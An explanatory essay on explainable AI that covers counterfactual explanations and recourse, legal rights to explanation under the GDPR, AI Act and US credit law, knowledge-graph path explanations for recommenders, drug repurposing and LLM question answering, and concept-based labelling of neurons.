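Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, consider only the person affected by a decision. They want explanations to help that person understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would bring a better result next time. They propose counterfactual explanations for all three aims.

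### Finding the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output if everything else had stayed the same. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to somebody who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant with a score of −0.3 has two simple counterfactuals. Either £7,500 more income or £5,000 less debt would add 0.3 and bring the score to 0.

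Anyone can work this out from a two-term formula, but a neural network requires a search. Wachter and colleagues reuse the machinery of training for it. Training adjusts a model's weights $w$ until its outputs fit the data. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, looking for the $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

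Here $x$ is the person's actual data, $y'$ is the output they wanted, and $d$ measures the distance between $x$ and the altered input $x'$. The first term penalizes missing the target, the second penalizes moving away from the actual data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the target matters. In practice, a program solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

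For the loan, the target is 0 and $d$ is the total change in thousands of pounds. When $\lambda$ is 10, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best answer is to change nothing. At 100, the best answer is to reduce debt by £3,600, which still leaves the score at −0.08. At 1,000, the reduction is £4,900, and it approaches £5,000 as $\lambda$ grows. Income never changes, because each thousand pounds moves the score by only 0.04, compared with 0.06 for debt.

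Counting in pounds works only when every feature is an amount of money. To compare features in different units, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of people's values from the middle value:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The same change then counts for less in a feature that varies widely from person to person. Adding up absolute changes, rather than their squares, also tends to give answers that change only a few features. With squared changes in pounds, the nearest approval for the loan applicant would require about £2,300 more income and £3,500 less debt, which is harder to remember and act on.

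The distance measure made a large difference when Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. With plain squared distances, the search produced impossible grade averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD weights, it changed only the exam score and, for Black students, their race. According to one result, the network would have predicted an average grade for a student if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white.

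A student can't act on a counterfactual that changes their race, but it gives them grounds for a complaint because it shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues add that this dependence does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. A counterfactual that leaves out race does not show that race had no effect. The same network's counterfactuals for white students did not mention race, even though race was one of its inputs. Similarly, a loan applicant who hears only about debt can't conclude that nothing else counted.

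A counterfactual is easy to test for fidelity in one respect, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered input and check whether the output changes. But a counterfactual does not describe the steps inside the model, and it need not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues imagine a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she weren't a Capricorn, he wouldn't trust her" correctly describes his belief, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

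### Why the nearest change can be bad advice

Often, several changes are equally near. Suppose the MAD is 12 for income and 8 for debt. Then 7.5 more income is at a distance of 7.5/12 = 0.625, and 5 less debt is at the same distance, 5/8 = 0.625. Every mixture of the two is just as near, such as 3 more income with 3 less debt. A slightly different group of past applicants would make one change nearer than the other, regardless of which this applicant finds easier. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several varied counterfactuals, which the search can find by starting from different random points. That gives the applicant a choice, though the bank still decides which ones to show.

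Some counterfactuals call for changes a person can't make. In a second test, on a network that predicted diabetes, one counterfactual gave a woman the insulin level at which her risk score would have been 0.51, but she can't set her insulin level directly. A designer can rule out changes to age or race for everybody, but other limits vary from person to person. For example, an applicant on a fixed pension can't raise their income, though another applicant might be able to.

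In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking people about two kinds of constraint before computing any advice. Hard constraints are features that a particular person cannot change, and soft constraints are differences in how difficult the remaining changes are. People would mark what they cannot change and then rank or rate the rest by difficulty, and the program would multiply its penalty for each change by that person's difficulty weight. The program would then advise the pensioner only about paying off debt.

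Hard constraints can also leave nothing to recommend. If the pensioner has no spare money for repayments either, no change open to them brings the score to 0. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Budde and colleagues found that hard constraints could make recommendations substantially less likely to reverse the decision, and less realistic. Soft constraints had smaller effects, but they did not stop the program from recommending changes to the features people least wanted to change. Taking personal limits into account also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult and how realistic the advice was. Budde and colleagues cite Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano's worry that the people who most often need such advice may have the least time, money and energy to follow it.

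A further problem is that changing one feature usually affects others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write that counterfactuals show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". (Recourse means the actions by which someone can reverse an unfavourable decision.) In their example, a lender approves a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. Somebody with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if borrowers save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 rise in salary also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval without the $25,000 rise in the first counterfactual.

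The advice can also fail because of side effects. Suppose the applicant with the score of −0.3 borrows £5,000 for a training course and then earns £7,500 more. Income has risen by the amount given in the counterfactual, but the new score is 1.9 − 1.2 − 1, which is −0.3 again. The counterfactual holds only if debt stays the same, and the applicant could not raise their income without borrowing.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of altered inputs. They need a causal model, a set of equations $F$ that gives each feature in terms of its causes and some background factors particular to the person. In the salary example, the equation for the balance is 0.3 × salary + $U$, where $U$ stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation for a proposed action $A$ goes as follows:

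1. Work backwards from the person's data to the background factors. A balance of 25 and a salary of 75 give $U$ = 25 − 22.5 = 2.5.
2. Set the feature that the person acts on to its new value, here a salary of 85.
3. Recompute whatever depends on it. The balance becomes 25.5 + 2.5 = 28.
4. Run the lender's rule on the result, which is 85 + 5 × 28 = 225.

The best advice is the cheapest action that passes the last step:

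$$\arg\min_{A} \; \mathrm{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad h\bigl(F_A(F^{-1}(x))\bigr) \neq h(x)$$

In this formula $h$ is the lender's decision rule, $F^{-1}$ stands for the first step, and $F_A$ is the set of equations after the action. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the features a counterfactual names is guaranteed to produce the result it describes only if those features don't affect any others.

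The version of this method described above requires the correct equation for every feature and assumes that no hidden cause affects several features at once. A bank seldom knows that much about its applicants' lives. The equations also have to come from outside the lender's model, just as the medical reason for MYCIN's tetracycline rule had to come from outside the program.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because they thought accurate causal models too difficult to build and to explain to lay people. They also pointed out that someone looking for mistakes in their data does not need a causal model. If the bank has recorded a repaid loan of £5,000 as outstanding, correcting the record changes the debt but not the income, as the counterfactual assumes. Budde and colleagues also regard counterfactuals without a causal model as mainly a way to audit a system. "With £5,000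 less debt you would have been approved" is therefore safer to use for finding a possible error than for planning the next two years. Recourse methods also assume that the bank will keep the same formula, which it may replace in that time.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that this was not a legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people do have such a right, and that its main purpose is to let them express their view of the decision and contest it.

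The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that implied very good credit. The Viennese court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this was not the assessment behind the refusal. The explanation was simple enough for CK to follow but apparently lacked fidelity.

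The Court of Justice of the European Union requires both qualities. To be faithful, an explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company must provide this explanation however complex its system is. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment did differ from the one it showed CK, the company has to explain the difference.

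The ruling also gives counterfactuals some legal support. National courts may find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A single counterfactual might still fall short, because the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. An applicant told only about £5,000 of debt does not learn that the company also used their income.

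CK also needed a way to check whether a new explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had recommended giving her the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not make such a list a general requirement. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. In those cases, a judge may be able to check the explanation's fidelity when the person cannot.

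Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for decisions in which people take part. According to the text of *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission website, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes most credit scoring. The organisation owes the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This wording requires explanations to be intelligible. It has no equivalent of "actually applied", although a court could reasonably hold that a false explanation is not meaningful. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article applies only where no other EU law grants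 the same right, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, expects it to have limited practical effect beside the GDPR.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted that summer, postponed many of the Act's rules but kept the general starting date, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, delays three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but this does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

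Article 86's practical reach is less certain, for two reasons. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in a postponed section, so a bank could argue that Article 86 applies to nothing before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Someone refused credit by an old, unaltered scoring system may therefore have to rely on the GDPR.

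In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must state the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary requires fidelity, meaning that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It requires less intelligibility than the European court does, since the lender may list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

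The commentary allows several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people have an average income of 46 and an average debt of 14. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 is 0.24 points behind them on income and 0.06 behind on debt, so the notice would put income first. This ordering is faithful to the formula and would help the applicant notice a wrong income figure, but the applicant would not learn from it that paying off £5,000 of debt was enough for approval.

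## Explaining a result by a path through a knowledge graph

A reason such as "length of residence" names an input to a credit decision but not what connects it to the refusal. A path through a knowledge graph can supply such a connection. Celino gives the example of John, to whom a recommender suggests an internet radio station, X:

- John — loves — hard rock
- hard rock — is a kind of — rock
- X — broadcasts — rock

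Together the triples form a chain from the listener to the station, and Celino considers this chain a human explanation as it stands. John can follow it or reject it, for instance if he finds every other kind of rock dull.

The recommender in this example worked by following links in a graph, so its paths also had fidelity. But another recommender might suggest X because people with John's listening history often play it. A program could then look up the same three triples and show them to him. Every triple would be true, but the path would be a post-hoc justification. John could not tell this by reading the path, because it depends on whether the recommender used the path to choose X.

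### Paths added to a finished recommendation

Musto, Narducci and colleagues (2018), in *Linked Open Data-based Explanations for Transparent Recommender Systems*, describe a program that can write reasons for the output of any recommender. It needs only a list of things the user liked and a list of recommendations, and it works in four steps:

1. It looks up each title in DBpedia, the public graph drawn from Wikipedia. If no title matches exactly, it takes the closest spelling. It always accepts the first result, so a film that shares its title with another may end up at the wrong node.
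2. It collects what DBpedia records about each item and keeps the properties that connect a liked item to a recommended one. Suppose a user liked *The Prestige*, *Sherlock Holmes* and *Psycho IV*, and the recommender suggests *Memento* and *Inception*. Christopher Nolan connects *The Prestige* to both suggestions, because he directed all three.
3. It scores every connecting property.
4. It puts the three best properties into a sentence template. The result tells the user, for example, that they "sometimes" like films directed by Nolan, such as *The Prestige*. The program chooses between "sometimes", "often" and "always" by counting how frequently the property occurs.

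The score of a property $p$ is

$$\text{score}(p) = \left(\alpha\,\frac{n_{p,\text{liked}}}{N_{\text{liked}}} + \beta\,\frac{n_{p,\text{rec}}}{N_{\text{rec}}}\right) \times \mathrm{IDF}(p)$$

The two fractions are the share of liked items and the share of recommended items that have the property. Musto and colleagues set both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to 0.5. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, a measure from search engines that shrinks as a property becomes more common. Its classical form is the logarithm of the ratio of all items to those that have the property.

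Suppose the catalogue holds 8,121 films, of which Nolan directed 8 and 4,000 are American. Nolan connects to one of the three liked films and both recommendations, so his score is (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1) × log(8,121/8), or 4.6. If all five films are American, the bracketed term for "American film" is 1, but its IDF is only 0.7, so its score is 0.7. Musto and colleagues added the IDF because very common properties would otherwise keep appearing in the explanations. The IDF substitutes for the background knowledge that leads people to blame *Challenger*'s seals and not the oxygen in the air.

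The IDF does not correct for uneven coverage in the graph. DBpedia supplied about 17 facts per film in Musto's catalogue but only about 9 per book. If Wikipedia's editors have written little about an item, it has few properties that it could share with other items.

A second version of the program follows one more link. In Musto's example, *Memento* and *Sherlock Holmes* have different directors, but DBpedia lists both directors as winners of an Edgar Award, so the award connects the films. The program scores a broader property like this award by adding the scores of the properties it covers and multiplying the sum by the broader property's own IDF.

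Musto and colleagues compared the two versions in a study with 680 participants. Each participant rated at least three films, three books and three musical artists, and then received recommendations from one of three algorithms, with explanations from one of the two versions. They rated the explanation of the top recommendation on five-point scales. They also rated the recommended item before and after watching a trailer, reading an excerpt or listening to some songs. A small gap between those ratings suggests that the explanation had given them an accurate idea of the item. Averaged over the three algorithms, the results were:

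| Measure | Version | Films | Books | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood why" (1 to 5) | Direct properties | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.42 |
| | Broader properties | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Trust in the recommender (1 to 5) | Direct properties | 3.39 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| | Broader properties | 3.55 | 3.41 | 3.46 |
| Gap between ratings (lower is better) | Direct properties | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | Broader properties | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

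Only the differences in trust were statistically significant. Broader properties made people trust the recommender slightly more, but did not reliably help them predict whether they would like the item. The study did not include a group without explanations. Musto and colleagues had found in earlier work that people preferred the team's explanations to ones that were not personalised or that cited only an item's popularity.

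The paper states that the program tells users why they might like an item, not how the algorithm chose it. The study shows how easily users can confuse the two. One of the algorithms, collaborative filtering, recommended what the 100 people with the most similar ratings had liked, and used no information about directors or genres. Participants who received its film recommendations gave an average of about 3.6 out of 5 to the statement that they understood why the system had recommended the film, although the plausible reason they had understood played no part in the choice. People whose recommender compared plot descriptions gave almost the same rating.

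The program also found fewer properties to use when explaining recommendations made by collaborative filtering. Its explanations for books contained an average of 1.83 properties out of a possible three, compared with 3.00 when the recommender compared descriptions. Including broader properties raised the average from 1.83 to 2.32, but almost any two books have something in common if a program searches far enough, so finding a connection does little to explain the recommendation.

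A true statement about a film may be enough for someone choosing what to watch, but it is less useful to someone who wants to change what the system recommends. If the recommender has no data on directors, a user who asks it for fewer Nolan films has misunderstood how it works.

### Paths that find the recommendation

Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, criticise paths that a program looks up after choosing an item as "detached from the actual decision-making process". Their system, PGPR (Policy-Guided Path Reasoning), searches for the item and the path together. Its graph contains Amazon customers, products, brands, categories and words from reviews. The search starts at the customer's node and takes up to three steps, for example from the customer to a phone she bought, from the phone to its brand, and from the brand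 to a phone case. At each step a neural network gives every available link a probability. The network learned these probabilities by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever a search ended at a suitable product.

The graph contains too many paths to try them all. For clothing, PGPR follows the 25 most probable first steps, the 5 most probable second steps from each of those, and then the single most probable third step. Of the resulting 125 paths, about 61 end at a product, and they lead to about 37 different products. Most products therefore have one or two paths, and PGPR shows the customer the most probable one. It then ranks the products by

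$$R(u,i) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{f(u,i)}{\max_j f(u,j)}\right), \qquad f(u,i) = \langle \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{r},\, \mathbf{i} \rangle + b_i$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{i}$ are the embeddings (rows of learned numbers) for the customer, the relation "purchase" and the product. The term in angle brackets measures how well the customer and relation together match the product. The term $b_i$ depends only on the product, so it can favour products that are popular with everybody.

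The path does not appear in this formula. Suppose PGPR reaches the phone case through its brand with probability 0.06 and through a word in a review with probability 0.02. It shows the customer the path through the brand. If that path did not exist, the case would keep its place in the list and the customer would see the other path. PGPR's path is therefore faithful to how the search found the case, but it does not explain why the case ranks above another product. Xian and colleagues claim that their explanations directly reflect how the system makes its decisions, but this is true only of the search.

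People also shape these paths in advance. *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024) points out that PGPR depends on hand-defined path patterns, which take time and expert knowledge to define and may be infeasible for long paths. These patterns help keep the explanations readable, but they also limit the kinds of reasons the system can give.

PGPR was more accurate than the other recommenders in its main comparison. On a measure that rewards placing the products people later bought near the top of the list, it beat the best of them by 4% for CDs and 65% for clothing. Xian and colleagues also mention a slightly more accurate recommender that uses embeddings alone and adds its paths afterwards, so searching by path may reduce accuracy slightly.

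### Paths for a drug prediction

A doctor has more at stake than a shopper, and may need a path in order to judge whether a prediction is worth investigating. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, a model that predicts new uses for existing drugs. It covers 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. Its knowledge graph has about 124,000 nodes, including drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms, and about 8 million edges.

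TxGNN gives every node an embedding and repeatedly updates it with the average of the neighbouring nodes' embeddings. After a few rounds, a disease's embedding reflects the genes, symptoms and other diseases around it. To score a drug for a disease, TxGNN multiplies their embeddings and a row of weights for the relation "indicated for" number by number, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability. The calculation uses the graph without following any individual path, because many edges contribute at once.

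The paths come from a separate step after training. A method called GraphMask gives each edge an importance between 0 and 1 to find a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce the predictions. TxGNN then shows the doctor paths that lead from the drug to the disease along important edges.

Huang and colleagues tested these importance scores by removing edges and measuring how well TxGNN picked out the right drugs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. TxGNN scored 0.890 with the whole graph, 0.886 with only the edges of importance above 0.5 (about 15% of the total), and 0.628 with only the other 85%. The important edges evidently carry most of the information that TxGNN uses. But 15% of the graph's 8 million edges is about 1.2 million, and a doctor sees only a handful of them, so the test supports the fidelity of the whole set more than that of any path on the screen.

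TxGNN predicts that amyl nitrite might treat NSIAD, a rare disorder in which the body retains too much water. The path runs from NSIAD to the gene AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, to the gene NPR1, and finally to amyl nitrite, which acts on NPR1. A doctor can see from this path which genes to think about, but not whether the drug should raise or lower NPR1's activity, or why that would help. Huang and colleagues add that explanation themselves, arguing that NPR1 helps the body excrete water, so more NPR1 activity could counteract the retention. They checked the paths for three rare diseases against medical evidence and found them consistent with it. This is a weak test because they gathered the evidence after seeing each path, and a gene usually has several known functions.

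Rare diseases also have few edges, because researchers have studied them less. TxGNN compensates by finding diseases that share neighbours with the rare disease and mixing their embeddings into that of the rare disease. A prediction may therefore depend on facts about another disease, and the path the doctor sees may not include that disease.

In a pilot study, five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. When they saw the paths, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher than without them, and they took longer over each decision. Eleven of the twelve experts found the predictions and explanations valuable. The accuracy result was only just statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret. Anyone who accepted all 16 predictions would have been right 75% of the time, so the paths could have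 raised accuracy merely by making the experts more willing to agree.

### Removing facts and retraining

When TxGNN predicts that a drug treats a disease, it predicts an edge that is missing from its graph. Many other models complete graphs in this way, usually from embeddings alone, and researchers have devised a variety of methods to explain them afterwards. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, bring these methods under one definition. An explanation is a set $X$ of triples from the data on which the model trained, and it should be as short and as effective as possible:

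$$\text{minimise } |X| \quad \text{and} \quad \text{maximise } \Psi(X)$$

The effect $\Psi$ depends on the type of explanation. A *necessary* explanation consists of facts that the prediction cannot do without. To measure its effect, one removes $X$ from the training data, trains the model again, and sees how far the predicted answer has fallen in the ranking of possible answers:

$$\Psi(X) = R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$$

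Suppose removing one fact moves the answer from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing two facts moves it to rank 31. Neither explanation is better, because the second has more effect but is longer. Lonardi and colleagues complain that researchers often compare methods by effect alone.

A *sufficient* explanation consists of facts that would support the prediction on their own. This can hardly be tested directly, because a model trained on only a few triples would learn nothing useful. Some methods instead attach copies of the facts to other entities and check whether the model makes the same prediction for them. This works only for facts that mention the subject of the prediction, so the explanation can omit facts the reader needs. Suppose a model predicts that Paris is in Europe, and the graph records that Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. A reader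 would want all three facts, but these methods can return only the first.

Lonardi and colleagues tested four methods, one of them in two settings, on 50 predictions that a model had ranked first. They removed the facts that each method identified as necessary and retrained the model. Between 72% and 96% of the predictions still ranked first. The most effective method, Kelpie, identified about four facts per prediction, and 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first without them. Most of the facts identified as necessary were therefore not necessary, although the experiment was small and used one model and one dataset.

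This could have happened for two reasons. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the methods estimate each fact's effect instead and can pick the wrong facts. Or the graph may contain other facts that support the same conclusion, in which case the conclusion doesn't depend on any one short explanation, and the program has to choose among several equally good ones.

Lonardi and colleagues add that the methods select facts only by their effect on a score, regardless of what the facts mean. The result may be faithful to the model and still mean nothing to a chemist or a doctor. It also doesn't establish a cause in the world. If the model ranks a treatment lower when a certain drug interaction is removed from its data, then the interaction affected the ranking, but only a laboratory can show whether it has any effect on the patient.

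### Altering the whole graph

Removing a few facts shows whether a model depends on those facts. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models depend on the meaning of a graph at all. The researchers trained question-answering models and recommenders with a normal knowledge graph, froze the models, and then altered every edge. In one version they replaced each relation with the least plausible alternative. In others they attached edges to the wrong nodes or deleted all but ten edges. They also trained a program to choose false relations that would destroy the graph's meaning while preserving the model's performance.

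The table shows results for MHGRN, a question-answering model, on two sets of common-sense questions, and for RippleNet, a film recommender. The film scores measure how reliably RippleNet ranks films people watched above films they did not.

| Graph given to the trained model | CommonsenseQA, % correct | OpenBookQA, % correct | Film recommendation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.21 | 68.00 | 97.46 |
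| Least plausible relations | 52.22 | 67.60 | 97.45 |
| Edges attached to wrong nodes | 52.22 | 67.00 | 93.42 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.00 | 67.60 | 90.22 |
| False relations chosen by the program | 55.52 | 67.70 | 97.25 |
| No graph at any stage | 53.41 | 62.00 | 91.30 |

On OpenBookQA, MHGRN did almost as well with ten edges as with the full graph. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's contribution with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4%, so most of its six-point advantage over a model without a graph cannot have come from facts it used from the graph while answering.

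On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple alterations wiped out the benefit of the graph, so MHGRN did depend on it there. But the trained program found false relations that preserved more than half the benefit, so some nonsensical graphs work well, though not all do. Raman and colleagues also noticed that some relations in the original graph were wrong and that the replacements occasionally corrected them.

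The film recommender needed the connections between nodes but not their labels. It lost about four points when edges led to the wrong nodes and almost nothing when the relations were false. If such a system explains that two films have the same director, it may well have used the link between them, but the label "director" made no difference to the result. A knowledge graph adds labels for the human reader, so a path can correctly show which nodes mattered but still mislead the reader about why they mattered.

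Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. For each possible answer, they used the path the model weighted most. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for being relevant to the question. Paths from the altered graph made less sense on OpenBookQA but scored about the same on CommonsenseQA. The raters agreed only slightly, so small differences mean little. Still, the low scores suggest that choosing a path by its weight in the model does not produce a human explanation.

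### Language models that answer from a graph

Unlike these systems, a language model can read the labels on a path. It has also memorised many of the graph's facts in training, so it can reach an answer through the graph or from memory and cite the same path in both cases.

Think-on-Graph, a widely used method, has a language model explore the graph one step at a time, keeping only the most promising nodes at each step. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) illustrates the method's weaknesses with a question about American directors who have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. The graph lists 97 winners, and a search that keeps three of them loses every director who worked only with the other 94. Some nodes have no readable name, so the language model has to judge Adrien Brody by the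 code "m.0f4vbz". After finding some directors, the model decides from memory which of them are American, and may wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British.

Liu and colleagues scored each answer by its source: 1 if a query on the graph produced it, 0.5 if the model used its memory to choose among candidates from the graph, and 0 if it came from memory alone. On a set of complex questions, Think-on-Graph averaged 30.3 out of 100 and a later method, PoG, averaged 37.1. A correct answer is poor evidence that a system used the graph, because a language model with no graph scored 47.7 out of 100 for accuracy on a simpler set.

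Their own method, CCoR, has the language model choose relations instead of nodes. For the Oscar question it builds the chain "award winner, worked with", which covers all 97 actors, and a second chain for nationality. A database then runs both chains as a query and returns the directors who satisfy them. CCoR averaged 69.1 on the complex questions. When the query succeeds, its path has the same kind of fidelity as the path in Celino's radio example, because following the links produced the answer. The language model's choice of relations remains unexplained. CCoR does not score 100 because it falls back on the model's memory when the search fails.

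Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, changed the facts given to language models to test what the models do with them. Classifying answers by source does not test this. The study gave models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions along with 50 triples from Wikidata, of which 23 on average lay on the path to the answer. Replacing all the other triples with unrelated facts changed accuracy by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the path as well reduced accuracy from 0.627 to 0.231 when the models could also use their own knowledge, and from 0.579 to 0.005 when Canedo told them to use only the facts supplied.

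On average, the path drives the answer. But the remaining 0.231 came almost entirely from memory. With the wrong facts, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. So for a well-known fact, a correct answer with a correct path does not show that the model needed the path. The path is better evidence on a company's private graph, which the model cannot have memorised. The risk there is that a false triple will produce a false answer, and the models in the study did not flag the wrong facts.

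Canedo also reports a "faithfulness" score of about 0.9, but this only measures the share of a model's cited triples that were among those it had been given. A model could answer from memory, then cite one of the triples it was given, and still get a perfect score.

A system can test whether a particular answer depends on a path by changing the path and asking the model again. If the triple about John's radio station is changed to say that X broadcasts jazz, and the model still recommends X to him as a rock station, it was not using that triple. *When to Trust* (2026) makes this kind of change to retrieved paths and prefers answers that have support and remain stable. However, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found that editing a model's written reasoning overstates how far the reasoning determines the answer. A stricter test changes the model's internal representation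 of a step so that it refers to something else, and checks whether the answer changes to the one that the new step implies. That paper studied reasoning that models wrote themselves, but editing a graph path could also overstate the path's influence, since an edit may disrupt the answer even if the model was not following the path.

When a graph is incomplete, an explanation that cites only the facts recorded in it may accompany a worse answer. For 43 of Canedo's questions, only 16 of the sets of triples contained the answer. Models restricted to those triples scored 0.270, while the same models scored 0.427 from memory, without the graph.

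A better search of the same graph cannot fully solve this problem. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) proves that an incomplete graph cannot, in general, distinguish a false path from a true one that nobody has recorded. Suppose the graph has no triple about whether X broadcasts rock. The graph is the same whether X does not broadcast rock or does and nobody has added the triple, so any rule that uses only the graph must give the same verdict in both cases. A system can still tell the user that it found no path and that the answer comes from the model's memory. CCoR already records when and why it falls back on memory, so it has the information for such a message.

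## Naming what a neural network detects with concepts from a knowledge base

An image classifier consists of layers of neurons, small units that each combine the numbers from the layer before into one new number, the activation. It contains no facts that a program could link into a path. Training sets how the neurons combine their inputs, but nobody names the neurons. "The network called this photograph a street because neuron 1 had an activation of 9" is therefore a machine explanation even when it is true. It could become a human explanation if somebody replaced "neuron 1" with a word for what makes that neuron active, such as "crosswalk".

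In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) name what a neural network detects with concepts from a knowledge base of about two million classes. Many earlier methods check a network for a short list of concepts picked in advance. Dalal's team objects that nobody has shown that these are the categories a network forms. They also don't want to explain one black box with another, so they find the concepts by logical reasoning that a person can follow.

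### Searching for a label

The method uses concept induction, a procedure from research on ontologies. Given positive examples, negative examples and a knowledge base, it searches for a description that is true of all the positives and none of the negatives. To label a neuron, the method uses images that activate it strongly as positives and images that activate it weakly or not at all as negatives. The result is a logical expression such as "the image contains a table and a bed".

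The reasoner works from tags, which are words people attached to each image to name the objects in it. A program links every tag to the class with the same name. The hierarchy then adds broader classes, so if it records that skyscrapers are buildings, an image tagged "skyscraper" also counts as containing a building. The network never receives the tags.

The classes come from Wikipedia's category system, which volunteers built without logic in mind. It contains loops, and if every class in a loop were a kind of the next, they would all be the same class. The researchers broke the loops with a rule of thumb, which left 1,860,342 classes.

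An exact search over such a hierarchy is very slow because the program has to consult a reasoner about every candidate description. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) note in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* that one run of the standard tool can take over two hours, and that this kind of analysis can need thousands of runs. They use ECII, a faster program that considers only a limited range of descriptions and works out the logical consequences of the hierarchy in advance.

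Usually no description separates the two sets perfectly, so ECII ranks the imperfect ones. For a description $E$, positives $P$ and negatives $N$, the score is

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|Z_1| + |Z_2|}{|P \cup N|}$$

where $Z_1$ is the set of positives that fit the description and $Z_2$ is the set of negatives that don't. Suppose 10 images activate a neuron strongly and 90 hardly activate it. "Crosswalk" fits 9 of the positives and 2 of the negatives, so its coverage is (9 + 88)/100, or 0.97. "Road" fits all 10 positives but also 30 negatives, which gives (10 + 60)/100, or 0.70.

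Coverage can be high even for a poor description when negatives far outnumber positives. A description that fitted none of the 100 images would still score 90/100. In the experiments described below, every label had a coverage above 0.96. One neuron received the label "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new images of paper towels and jars activated it.

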